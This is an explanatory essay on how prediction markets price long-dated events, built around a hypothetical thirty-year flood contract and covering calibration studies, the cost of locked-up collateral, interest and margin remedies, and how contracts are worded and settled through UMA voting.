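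Suppose the town also runs a yearly market on whether a winter tide will cover the quay steps. The geologist puts the chance at 80% every year and the harbour master puts it at 50%. Each has $100, so the price is halfway between their estimates, at 65 cents. Under the Kelly rule, the geologist stakes (0.80 − 0.65)/0.35 of her money, or $42.86, on YES, and the harbour master stakes (0.65 − 0.50)/0.65 of his, or $23.08, on NO. Each stake buys about 66 contracts.

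If the tide covers the steps, she wins his $23.08. She now has $123.08, or 61.5% of the money, and he has $76.92. Neither has changed their mind, but next year's price is

0.615 × 0.80 + 0.385 × 0.50 = 0.68.

If the steps had stayed dry, she would have had only 28.6% of the money, and the next price would have been 59 cents.

These shares equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each trader being the right forecaster, starting from even odds. Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that holds for any run of outcomes. They measured each forecast's error as ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The market's total error over all the bets exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's share of the money at the start. For a trader who starts with half the money, the limit is 0.69, however long the market runs. For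 one who starts with 1%, it is 4.6, so a well-informed but poor trader can take a long time to bring the price close to their forecast.

Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule prescribes. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as moving one's belief part of the way towards the market price and then staking the full Kelly amount, and that it reduces the bettor's weight in the price accordingly. If the harbour master stakes half the Kelly amount in the first year, his opinion counts for half as much as the geologist's, and the price is 70 cents instead of 65.

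All of this depends on bets being settled. The yearly tide market would move money from traders who were wrong to those who were right 34 times by 2060, but the flood contract would do so only once, after the wall has or hasn't been built. Traders can make or lose money sooner by reselling the contract, but this rewards them for guessing what other people will pay later. Reselling improves the price only if later traders are better informed.

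Dubach cites research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) that attributes most of Polymarket's price discovery, the process by which new information gets into the price, to a few percent of its accounts. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) describes similar findings from studies of the Iowa markets, where a small group of traders corrected everyone else's biases. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a price needs only enough informed money to correct it, but it makes "the wisdom of crowds" a misleading description. A few percent of accounts on a busy exchange can still be thousands of people, but in the harbour road market they might be the geologist alone. Some of the accounts responsible for price discovery may also belong to insiders.

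### How often events happen at a given price

A price is well calibrated if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Bettors and researchers have long known of a common miscalibration, the favourite-longshot bias, in which likely outcomes are priced too low and unlikely ones too high. As a result, someone who bets on every longshot loses more than someone who bets on every favourite.

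Manski's model gives one possible reason, which he credits to earlier work on horse races. Suppose the true chance is 80% and traders' beliefs are scattered evenly on either side of it. At a price of 80 cents, only half of them would want to buy YES, but the market balances at that price only if 80% do, so the price must fall below 80 cents. Other explanations include a taste for risk, a tendency to overrate small chances, trading fees, and the cost of locking up money until the contract pays.

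The largest recent test is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who collected 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le compared prices with outcomes by subject and by the time left until the market closed, and summarised each group with a slope. To use the slope, turn the price into odds and raise the odds to that power. A slope of 1 means that the prices need no correction. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50 cents, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

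| Subject | Under an hour left | One to two days | One week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

A political contract at 70 cents with a week to go has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising this to the power 1.83 gives 4.7, which is a probability of about 83%. The full correction also has a term for prices that are uniformly too high or too low, which this example sets to zero. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from Kalshi's rules. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hours. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest forecast, but the data can't confirm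 this.

The table is less precise than it looks because many trades concern the same event and so aren't independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, Le estimated that about half the variation between slopes was noise, but the finding about politics still held.

Large political trades on Kalshi took place at worse prices than small ones, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. One might expect the opposite if money always moved to better forecasters. But Le didn't find a reliable difference of this kind on Polymarket, and large trades aren't always made by rich or successful traders.

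A poorly calibrated price can still be useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Politics had by far the worst calibration of Le's six subjects but the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports. Political prices did more to separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't, even though they were too close to 50%. A forecaster who gave every contract the same probability, equal to the share of events that happen, would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which events were more likely. Some subjects are harder to forecast than others, so these scores don't show that political traders are more skilful than sports bettors.

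### Comparisons with polls, experts and AI

The best-known evidence for prediction markets comes from comparing Iowa's election market with polls. Maresca summarises a 2008 study by Berg and colleagues, who compared the market's prices with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and its average error on the eve of an election was 1.33 percentage points. It also significantly outperformed the polls more than 100 days before the vote.

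That is a good record, but the comparison favours the market. Pollsters ask how people would vote today, and the answer is not necessarily a forecast for November. Iowa's traders could read every poll and adjust for the usual swings of a campaign. A fairer comparison would be with a forecaster who did the same. Five elections are also a small sample, however many polls came out during them.

Professional forecasters are harder to beat. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a study published by the Federal Reserve, compares Kalshi's contracts on the economy with surveys and financial markets. Kalshi lists contracts on whether an economic figure will exceed various levels, and the differences between their prices give a probability for each range. If "above 4%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22, the implied chance that the figure will fall between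 those levels is 18%.

Kalshi's average error in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate about 150 days ahead was very similar to that of the professionals whom the New York Fed surveys. On the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, Kalshi's most likely outcome was right, a statistically significant improvement over interest-rate futures. Part of that advantage is because the researchers compared Kalshi's most likely outcome with the average rate implied by futures. If there is a 5% chance of a cut and the Fed leaves the rate unchanged, the most likely outcome is exactly right but the average is slightly off.

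Kalshi also did significantly better than the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists, on headline inflation. The two were about equal on unemployment and on core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. Diercks and colleagues put more weight on Kalshi's other advantages. Its prices cover the whole range of outcomes and change within minutes of the news, while the New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks. For a decision about a sea wall, speed hardly matters. If a market is only as accurate as a good survey, the town might do as well to survey engineers and oceanographers.

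Pooled forecasts from tournaments are another serious alternative. Le cites the Good Judgment Project, in which structured teams of forecasters achieved strong calibration without trading. Le also cites research showing that moving underconfident pooled forecasts further from 50% can improve them, which is the same correction that the slopes make to prices. A fair comparison would therefore correct both the pool and the price, or neither, and would use the same questions at the same time, since later forecasts can draw on more news.

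Tests of AI forecasters need further precautions. A model's training data may include the outcome, or the model may look up the market price and repeat it. Dubach mentions a 2026 test by Young on Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts, in which a statistical model with 43 inputs did slightly worse than the exchange's prices. That test used a narrow program on a very short-term question, so it doesn't show how the general models of late 2026, which can read tide records and ground surveys, would compare with a market on the harbour road.

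AI models can also trade, as language models did in Maresca's simulated markets, and a model that forecasts better than the price should make the price more accurate. But as with the ground survey, the winnings in the town's market might not cover the cost of running the model. The town could instead ask several models directly and publish their answers for traders to use or bet against.

### From weeks to decades

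None of this evidence covers contracts that run nearly as long as the flood contract. Le's longest category is "over a month", and the data span four and a half years, so no contract in them can have run longer. Maresca also describes a study by Page and Clemen (2013) of 1,787 Intrade markets, which found that prices were reasonably well calibrated when a market was near its end but significantly biased for events further in the future.

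Le's corrections can't simply be extended to 2060 either. If the town treats the flood as a weather question and uses the slope for contracts with over a month left, a price of 30 cents becomes a probability of 24%. If it treats the flood as a political question, because so much depends on whether the council builds a wall, the probability is 19%. There is no good reason to prefer either number. Le tried to predict the slopes for one subject from those for the others, and the predictions were poor. A flood in the 2050s differs more from Kalshi's daily temperature contracts than those contracts differ from sports contracts.

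Checking long-range prices against outcomes would take many contracts as well as many years. To tell a true frequency of 24% from one of 30% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need over 200 independent contracts priced at 30 cents. (The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*), and the six-point gap is twice that when *n* is about 233.) A market could list a flood contract for each of two hundred coastal towns, but the outcomes wouldn't be independent. If the oceans rise faster than traders expect, most of the towns will flood, and the prices will all look too low. Researchers might learn little more from two hundred such contracts than from a handful.

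The town could at least use short contracts to test the traders. It could list yearly questions on the height of the tides and the sinking of the quay, publish the results, and see which traders make money. By 2035 it would know whether its market could forecast the tide well a year ahead. A good record would be a reason to trust the traders' knowledge of the harbour, but much less of a reason to trust their view of the ice sheets, which might matter more to the road by 2055.

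## Keeping long-dated prices accurate while money is tied up

Good forecasters can still leave a distant contract at the wrong price, because anyone who corrects it has to lock money away until settlement. Suppose the council has already raised the harbour road by ten metres, and everyone knows that it can't flood. A NO contract is then certain to pay $1. But if government bonds yield 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest on collateral, anyone who pays more than 96 cents for the contract a year before settlement would do better to buy a bond (1/1.04 = 0.96). The limit falls to 68 cents with ten years to run and 31 cents with thirty.

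YES and NO together cost about $1, so if nobody will pay more than 31 cents for NO, the price of YES can be as high as 69 cents. Everybody knows that YES is worthless, but nobody can profit by pushing its price down. A trader who wants to sell YES without owning any has to mint a pair for $1, sell the YES for 69 cents and keep the NO, which has then cost 31 cents and is no better an investment than a bond. Nothing pushes the price to 69 cents in particular, so it could stay at 5 cents or 50, wherever the last trade or the opening quote left it.

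Uncertain outcomes also have a range of prices that nobody corrects. Let *D* be the discount factor, and suppose all the traders agree that the chance of a flood is *q*. YES is worth *qD* today and NO is worth (1 − *q*)*D*. Traders will buy YES if it costs less than *qD*, and NO if YES costs more than 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*. Between those two prices, a bond beats both contracts. The range is always 1 − *D* wide:

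| Years to settlement | Most that a sure NO is worth | Highest uncorrected price of an impossible YES | Uncorrected YES prices if everyone says 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 4 cents | 29 to 33 cents |
| 10 | 68 cents | 32 cents | 20 to 53 cents |
| 30 | 31 cents | 69 cents | 9 to 78 cents |

The town's subsidy is far too small to overcome this. When the geologist moved the automated market maker from 50% to 60%, she paid $223 and expected to gain $20. The same $223 in bonds would earn about $500 in interest over thirty years at 4% a year. She might still trade if she expected other people to agree with her within a year or two, because she could then sell, but the buyer's money would be tied up for the remaining 28 years.

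The discount factor here depends on what traders can earn elsewhere, not on how much the town should care about people in the 2050s.

### The pull towards 50 cents

Werner Antweiler, an economist at the University of British Columbia, ran a Canadian election market for over two decades. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), he worked out how the cost of tying up money affects the two sides of a bet. In UBC News' *Why Canada shouldn't embrace prediction markets* (2026), he says the most useful predictions concern events years ahead, such as climate change.

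The two sides of a contract put up different amounts of money. Suppose a YES contract is worth 20 cents. If it sells for 18, the buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If it sells for 22, a buyer of NO pays 78 cents for something worth 80 and expects to make less than 3%. If other investments return 8% over the same period, traders will correct the first error and leave the second. Above 50 cents, YES is the more expensive side, so traders will correct prices that are too high and leave some that are too low. Locked-up money therefore pulls prices towards 50 cents, as in the favourite-longshot bias.

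Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reached a similar conclusion. Let *b* be the amount that a dollar invested today will have become by settlement, so that *b* = 1/*D*. At a price of *p*, a trader with belief *q* buys neither contract if

1 − (1 − *p*)*b* < *q* < *pb*.

When YES costs 30 cents with a year to go, people who put the chance of a flood between 27.2% and 31.2% buy neither side. The range extends further below 30% than above it because NO costs more than YES. With ten years to go, only people who put the chance above 44% would buy YES. Nobody would buy NO, even if they were certain the road would stay dry, because it costs 70 cents and is worth at most 68. With thirty years to go, a buyer of YES would have to be 97% sure of a flood. Maresca presents Antweiler's model and this one as different explanations, but their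 cut-offs are identical.

At 4% interest, *D* falls below one half after about eighteen years. Beyond that, nobody would hold either contract to the end at prices in a middle range, whatever they believe. At thirty years, this range runs from 31 to 69 cents. If the town opened its market at 50%, forecasters who disagreed with the price would have no reason to trade unless they hoped to resell.

The direction of the bias depends partly on how traders' beliefs are distributed. Page and Clemen proved that a little discounting moves the price towards 50 cents if, roughly speaking, beliefs cluster around a single peak. They also simulated markets of 10,000 traders and found the largest distortions near zero and one. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to a two-year contract on an event with a 5% chance, and the predicted price was 11.5 cents.

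### Why the discount can't apply to both sides

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give a simple equation for the effect of waiting:

price = expected payoff × discount factor.

The equation can't hold for both YES and NO if traders can cash in complete sets immediately. With a year to go and a 30% chance of a flood, the equation gives 29 cents for YES and 67 cents for NO, a total of 96 cents. But cashing in sets keeps the total close to $1, so at least one price has to be higher than the equation predicts. When one outcome is nearly certain, the likely side sells at a discount, and the unlikely side is overpriced by the same amount.

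For the same reason, the town can't correct a thirty-year price by dividing it by the discount factor. If YES trades at 30 cents and NO at 70, dividing would give a 97% chance of a flood and a more than 200% chance of a dry road.

The best-known example is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months NO cost about 96 cents, so a trader would make about 4.2% by locking up money for most of the year. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) puts the total wagered at $3.3 million. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* reports that, at a slightly higher price, a trader had to tie up $971,000 to make $29,000.

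*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (Neyman, 2025) discusses the theory that people bought YES because they expected holders of NO to want their cash back for other bets. Those holders would have to sell, which would raise the price of YES. Cash is especially valuable on Polymarket in election years. In June 2024, prices on the exchange implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, when Neyman thought 1% was about right. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year by not betting against them, four times the bond rate used above.

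The cost of waiting doesn't explain the whole price of YES, though. Neyman also mentions the risk that the US government might freeze Polymarket's assets. In early 2026, YES in the following year's market rose from under 2 cents to about 4. Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket* attributes the rise to a second market on whether the first would pass 5%, which gave some traders a reason to push the price up. The following year's market has since drawn over $70 million of trading (Parry, 2026, *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*), so heavy trading hasn't removed the distortion.

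### Evidence from Intrade and Polymarket

Page and Clemen tested their model on 512,612 Intrade trades, in markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87% of the time. For political markets alone, the figures were 11% and 93%. This bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

Traders often know less about distant events, but that alone wouldn't produce this pattern. Their ignorance should bring prices closer to 50 cents, yet if they judge it correctly, events priced at 80 cents will still happen 80% of the time.

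Page and Clemen also tested whether traders could have profited from the bias by buying above 50 cents and selling below. In the later half of the markets, this rule returned 9.55% on average, but a discount rate of 25% cancelled the gain. That is a high rate, though perhaps not for someone who can move money quickly from one good bet to the next, since five bets in a row that make 2% each return more than 10%. This may be why the bias persisted even though Intrade paid interest, which it did only on balances above $20,000.

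One of Page and Clemen's findings doesn't fit the model. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should pay more than 95 cents for a contract with a year or more to run, but some people did. The two researchers suggest that these buyers enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. A long wait may therefore drive out people who trade on information and leave those with other motives.

Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the discount directly by looking at outcomes that were practically certain, where the gap between the price and a dollar must be mostly discount. From all 323,342 Polymarket markets listed by the end of 2025, they selected those that lasted at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped markets in which the price later reversed sharply. They then took the highest prices at each length of time before settlement and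 converted the gaps into annual rates. The average rate was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9%, depending on how far below the very highest prices they set the cutoff.

They then tested how much of the bias these rates could explain, using 154,298 daily observations from 4,273 markets, all priced at 90 cents or more. The average payout exceeded the price by a further 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. Correcting for the discount reduced this gradient by 48% at the lowest of the three rates and by 88% at the highest. When they corrected each group of events using rates estimated from the other groups, the reductions were 56% to 93%.

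These percentages assume that the outcomes of the chosen contracts were certain. Any real doubt about an outcome is counted as part of the discount, so the estimated rates are too high. Dropping the markets that reversed also removes some favourites that lost, which makes the remaining favourites look more underpriced than they were. This could explain part of the gradient, because longer markets have more time to reverse. Quotes in thin markets may also have been out of date.

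The correction also did little for overall accuracy. With more than 180 days left, it reduced the average squared gap between prices and frequencies by 20% but improved the Brier score by only 0.6%, because most of the forecasting error came from uncertainty about the outcome. A test on contracts above 90 cents is weak evidence about how the correction would perform on a flood contract priced at 30 cents.

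Traders may be reluctant to commit money until 2060 because they can use it profitably in the meantime. In the Polymarket data, the estimated rates before the 2024 election had a weak positive correlation with the interest rate on Aave, a crypto lending service. Some traders also bought contracts whose outcome was already known and waited for the official settlement. The most profitable account made $23,616 from almost 35,000 such trades, typically holding each for about an hour.

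### Simulated traders and the longest horizons

Maresca's simulation separated the effect of waiting from the effect of having less information. Each of its 400 markets had ten traders with $10,000 each, all played by the language model GPT-5.2. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability. Half of the markets were due to settle in four days and half in two years. Half of each group paid interest on positions. After trading, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset, which paid 8% over two years, or a risky one with an expected return of 20%.

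Without interest, the average error in the final price was 2.05 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.77 in the two-year markets. The wait added 0.72 points, compared with about 6 in the extended version of Antweiler's model. Interest cut the added error by 83%, to 0.12 points. Interest had a larger effect on participation. Traders finished the four-day markets with 75% of their wealth in contracts. In the two-year markets they finished with 17% without interest and 62% with it. But interest didn't reliably narrow the final spread, which averaged 2.7 cents in the two-year markets without interest and 2.3 with it.

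People may not behave this way, because the traders were models that were told settlement was two years away but never had to wait. Maresca also left out cautious traders because they had hardly used the market in trial runs, but real long-dated markets are thin partly because such traders stay out of them.

Maresca argues that language models trade more like textbook investors than people do and so should, if anything, respond more strongly to the cost of waiting, but the prices are evidence against this. When a safe asset pays 8%, a NO contract with a 95% chance of paying is worth 88 cents. An average error of under three points puts its price at about 92 cents or more, so some of the models apparently accepted less than the safe return. People who insisted on the safe return would leave a larger bias.

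None of this evidence covers a horizon close to the flood contract's. The longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days, Gebele and Matthes's charts of the gradient stop at 365 days, and Maresca's two-year horizon was hypothetical. Extrapolation doesn't help much either. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years, the curve gave implausible biases of more than 30 points for events with true probabilities of 5% and 95%. The thirty-year figures in the table above come from compound interest alone, and no one has observed how traders behave over such a long wait.

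### Paying for the wait or shortening it

An exchange could shorten the wait by paying out before the outcome is known, if its settlement rules allow that. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to keep the collateral in bonds and pass the interest on to traders. If they can earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange pays 4% on the current value of their positions, they give up no interest by waiting. If a flood has a 30% chance of happening, YES can then be worth 30 cents and NO 70 cents.

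Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward for some long-running markets in September 2025. Under its terms, Polymarket pays the reward from its own treasury and can change the rate. None of the 13 eligible events was later than the 2028 presidential election. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stayed closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons. This is what one would expect if interest helps, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules.

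A small shortfall in the interest an exchange pays adds up over thirty years. Suppose good traders can make 6% elsewhere and the exchange pays 4%. A NO contract that is certain to pay $1 is then worth 98 cents to them with one year to run, but only 55 cents with thirty. Paying interest on selected markets may also draw money away from the rest. Gebele and Matthes point out that a trader could hold both YES and NO in a market that pays interest and collect the 4% without betting on anything, though they hadn't yet seen clear signs of this.

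Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. In a simple version, the winner would receive a share in an index fund instead of a fixed dollar. People who would have owned the fund anyway would lose nothing by waiting.

The price of a contract that pays in fund shares can misstate the probability if the fund's value is related to the outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a flood, and a share will be worth $2 if the road floods and $4 if it doesn't. The right to a share if the road floods has an expected value of 0.3 × $2, or $0.60, and the right to a share if it stays dry has an expected value of 0.7 × $4, or $2.80. The flood contract would therefore trade at 0.60/3.40, or about 18% of a share, even though everyone puts the chance at 30%. Traders who value a dollar more when times are bad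 would set the price closer to 30%. One harbour road has little to do with world share prices, but the distortion could be serious for a contract on a war or on rapid melting of the ice sheets.

Polymarket can also release some of the collateral when several contracts concern the same question. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B will get $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. The exchange can therefore pay the trader $1 now and replace the two contracts with a YES on C. In general, NO contracts on *m* outcomes are equivalent to *m* − 1 dollars plus a YES on each of the others. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain NO contracts were priced closer to $1 in markets with this feature, especially in markets with many outcomes.

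It would help the town less. Suppose the exchange lists eight ranges for the sea level in 2055 and everybody knows which one is right. With thirty years to go, the correct YES is worth only 31 cents. The other 69 cents are now spread over seven impossible ranges, at about 10 cents each, so each error is smaller but the total is the same. A question with only two outcomes, such as whether the road floods, doesn't benefit.

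The last remedy is margin, where traders deposit only part of what they could lose and add more if the price moves against them. If buyers had to deposit only a tenth of the price and never had to add to it, a NO contract certain to pay out in thirty years would be worth about 82 cents instead of 31. Borrowing against a fully paid contract would help less, because the lender would charge interest for the same wait.

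Margin brings back the risk of default. The price of wheat usually moves gradually enough for an exchange to ask for more money in time, but a storm in the 2050s could raise the flood contract from 30 cents to a dollar overnight. Someone who had bought NO at 70 cents with 7 cents down would owe another 63. If that person were bankrupt or dead by then, the exchange would have to cover the loss or leave the winner unpaid.

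## Wording the question and settling it

Even if the collateral survives into the 2050s, somebody will have to decide whether the harbour road flooded. A wave might wash across it for ten seconds, or a burst main might leave it under a foot of fresh water. The council might have moved the road inland in 2040. Most of the people who wrote the question will be dead or retired by then, so whoever settles it will have to rely almost entirely on the written rules.

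### What the rules need to cover

According to Polymarket's documentation, each market's rules specify the source for the outcome, the date from which the market can be settled, and how ambiguous cases are handled. Payment depends on these rules, since the title only describes the question.

Rules can fail because they leave out a possible outcome. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship had two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket could settle only one of the contracts in that market as true. Rules can also fail because traders disagree about how to apply a single word. In June 2026 the US and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities,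 and traders disputed whether an interim deal was enough.

A threshold set in dollars can stop measuring what it was meant to measure as prices rise. The Foresight Exchange, an early prediction market that opened in 1996, had a question on whether the US government would collapse by 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* found it still trading at 20% when gold cost about $1,700 an ounce, likely because a clause counted a gold price of $2,500 as a sign of collapse. Gold passed $2,500 in August 2024, though the government had not collapsed. Similarly, if the town defined a flood as one that causes $1 million of damage, inflation could mean that damage needing only a minor repair meets that threshold by 2055.

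The source may also change or disappear. One Polymarket contract concerns activity in the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and its rules rely on the company Arkham to identify the wallets. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that challengers have disputed two proposals to settle the contract as YES. Arkham could revise its list, and over thirty years it could easily go out of business. A long contract therefore needs to name a successor to its source and a way to pay out if no record survives.

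The simplest such payment is 50 cents for each contract. But a trader who had bought YES at 30 cents would then gain 20 cents from the loss of the data, and might want the tide gauge to break. Paying each side its average price over the month before the failure would remove most of that gain.

### Whether something happens and when

The price of a contract on whether something will happen by a certain date depends on both how likely traders think the event is and when they expect it. On 21 February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, the Polymarket contract on a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents, and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders expected a strike, but not that week. Anyone who saw only the price of the February contract might have thought a strike was unlikely even in the following months.

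Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder and read it as a single forecast of the date. The price for the latest deadline, π, estimates the chance that the event happens at all within the period. Dividing an earlier price by π gives *G*, the chance that the event happens by the earlier deadline if it happens by the latest one. For a strike by 28 February, *G* was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. If the event then happens between two deadlines, the forecast's log score is

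log₂ π + log₂[*G*(later deadline) − *G*(earlier deadline)].

The π term scores the forecast of whether the event would happen, and the *G* term scores the forecast of when.

Fan and colleagues measured how much traders knew about whether and when an event would happen by comparing the scores with those of less informed forecasts. The baseline for whether was how often similar events happen, and the baseline for when was a forecast with the same π but a constant daily chance of the event. In 12,573 daily readings from 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether and 0.04 bits about when, so timing accounted for only about an eighth of the information. The timing estimate is uncertain because the ladders came from just 45 separate conflicts, and its margin of error includes zero.

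Traders were much better at anticipating events with a known date. One day before the first web report of each event, the most-traded contract stood at 50 cents or more for all 51 central-bank decisions, but for only 56% of 193 unscheduled geopolitical events. For 42 of the unscheduled events, Fan and colleagues could read a likely date from the ladder a day ahead, and it fell a median of 18 days after the event. The dates tended to be late even though, by their accounting, more money changed hands over when events would happen than over whether they would.

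Timing matters to the town because a wall that takes ten years to build can't prevent a flood in 2031. A 30-cent contract on a flood by 2055 doesn't show whether the danger begins next winter or in 2050. Suppose the town listed a ladder, and a flood by 2035 traded at 3 cents, by 2045 at 10 and by 2055 at 30. Two-thirds of the estimated risk would fall between 2045 and 2055, and the council could wait for a better survey. However, the cost of waiting distorts the later prices more than the earlier ones, and Fan's ladders covered weeks and months rather than decades.

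### A contract that could be settled in 2056

The original flood contract covers 2050 to 2059 and says nothing about depth, duration or evidence. The town could replace it with a ladder of three contracts, with deadlines at the end of 2035, 2045 and 2055. These are possible rules for the last one:

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | Seawater at least 10 centimetres deep covers the brass marker outside the harbour office for 30 minutes without a break |
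| Period | From the start of trading until midnight, local time, on 31 December 2055 |
| Source | The water-level record that the national hydrographic office publishes for the marker |
| If the source fails | The record of the office's legal successor. If there is none, the nearest tide gauge and the latest survey of the marker's height. If those are missing too, a majority of three engineers appointed by the regional court |
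| Special cases | Rain and burst pipes don't count. The marker's position counts even if the road moves. A flood counts whether or not the town has built a wall |
| Settlement | Draft finding by 31 March 2056, objections until 30 April, payment on 31 May |

These rules measure depth from the marker instead of from a fixed national level, so a sinking quay makes a flood more likely, as it should. But if the council raises the quay and its marker by a metre, the chance of a flood drops. That is fine if the town wants to know whether this spot will be under water, but misleading if it wants to know how high the sea will rise.

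The precise threshold can also exclude floods that matter to the council. Nine centimetres of water for a week would ruin every cellar on the quay, and the contract would still settle as NO. The phrase "serious flooding" would be closer to what the council cares about, but traders would then have to guess what a future judge will consider serious.

Nobody can foresee every odd case that will come up over thirty years, so the rules should also allow clarifications. Polymarket publishes these as "additional context" and doesn't let them change a question's basic intent. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 official clarifications among about 185,000 questions up to November 2025. Most came before anyone had proposed an outcome, but even these can change the value of contracts people have already bought.

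### Who decides

The exchange's own staff could settle the contract and use common sense, for instance by ignoring a sensor that reports four metres of water on a calm day. But the exchange may want to avoid upsetting some of its traders, and it may not exist in 2056. An outside judge would be more independent, but somebody has to pay for one, as the designers of the Policy Analysis Market found.

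Settling a contract by a published measurement leaves less to argue about. For its contracts on whether an asset's price will rise or fall, Polymarket uses a data feed from the company Chainlink. A program compares the average price at the start with the average at the end, and the same data always produce the same result. But the program would settle a contract even if the feed were faulty, which is why the rules for the harbour road leave the final decision to three engineers.

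For most other questions, Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain system that refers contested outcomes to a vote of its token holders. Such a vote can handle any question that people can put into words, and it doesn't rely on one company's employees. But the voters don't need to know anything about the subject, and anyone can buy more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes having language models read the rules and the evidence first and pass only the ambiguous cases to people.

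### How UMA settles a Polymarket contract

The procedure has up to six steps:

1. When Polymarket creates a market, a program sends UMA a request for the outcome. This can happen months before anyone could know the answer.
2. When the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, typically $750. The possible payments are YES, NO and an even split.
3. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
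4. A dispute opens a new round with a new proposal. If someone disputes that one as well, the question goes to the token holders.
5. People post evidence and argue on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
6. Token holders have 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 to reveal them. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens that the voter has staked, meaning deposited with UMA.

A disputed question usually takes four to six days to settle. Winners can't collect until the process ends, even if everybody already knows what happened.

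UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the voting rules from the system's launch in 2023. Voters had to cast at least 5 million tokens, with 65% of all staked tokens behind the same answer. Otherwise the vote moved to the next round. Voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and those who had voted correctly shared the lost tokens.

"Wrong" here means different from the answer that won. Someone with 10,000 tokens who votes for the truth and is outvoted loses ten of them to the majority. Each voter therefore does best by predicting how the others will vote. Voters usually settle on the truth, because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to choose it if large token holders have visibly backed another answer. Hiding the votes helps, but a large holder can still announce a position on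 Discord.

Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to restrict who can propose answers in chosen markets to a list of approved accounts, although its documentation says that anyone can propose one. Approved accounts need at least five recent proposals with 95% accuracy. Anyone can still dispute a proposal. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, but the comparison is with a single earlier month, and an easier mix of questions may explain some of the difference.

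Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Roughly 1,400 of them led to a fresh proposal, and only about 200 went further. Polymarket's administrators can also pause a market or settle it by hand, but pauses, flags and other administrative actions came to 27 over the whole period. The 1% dispute rate is more reassuring for a football result than for the harbour road, because few of the questions Nechepurenko counted had rules written thirty years before they were settled.

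### A suit and a minerals deal

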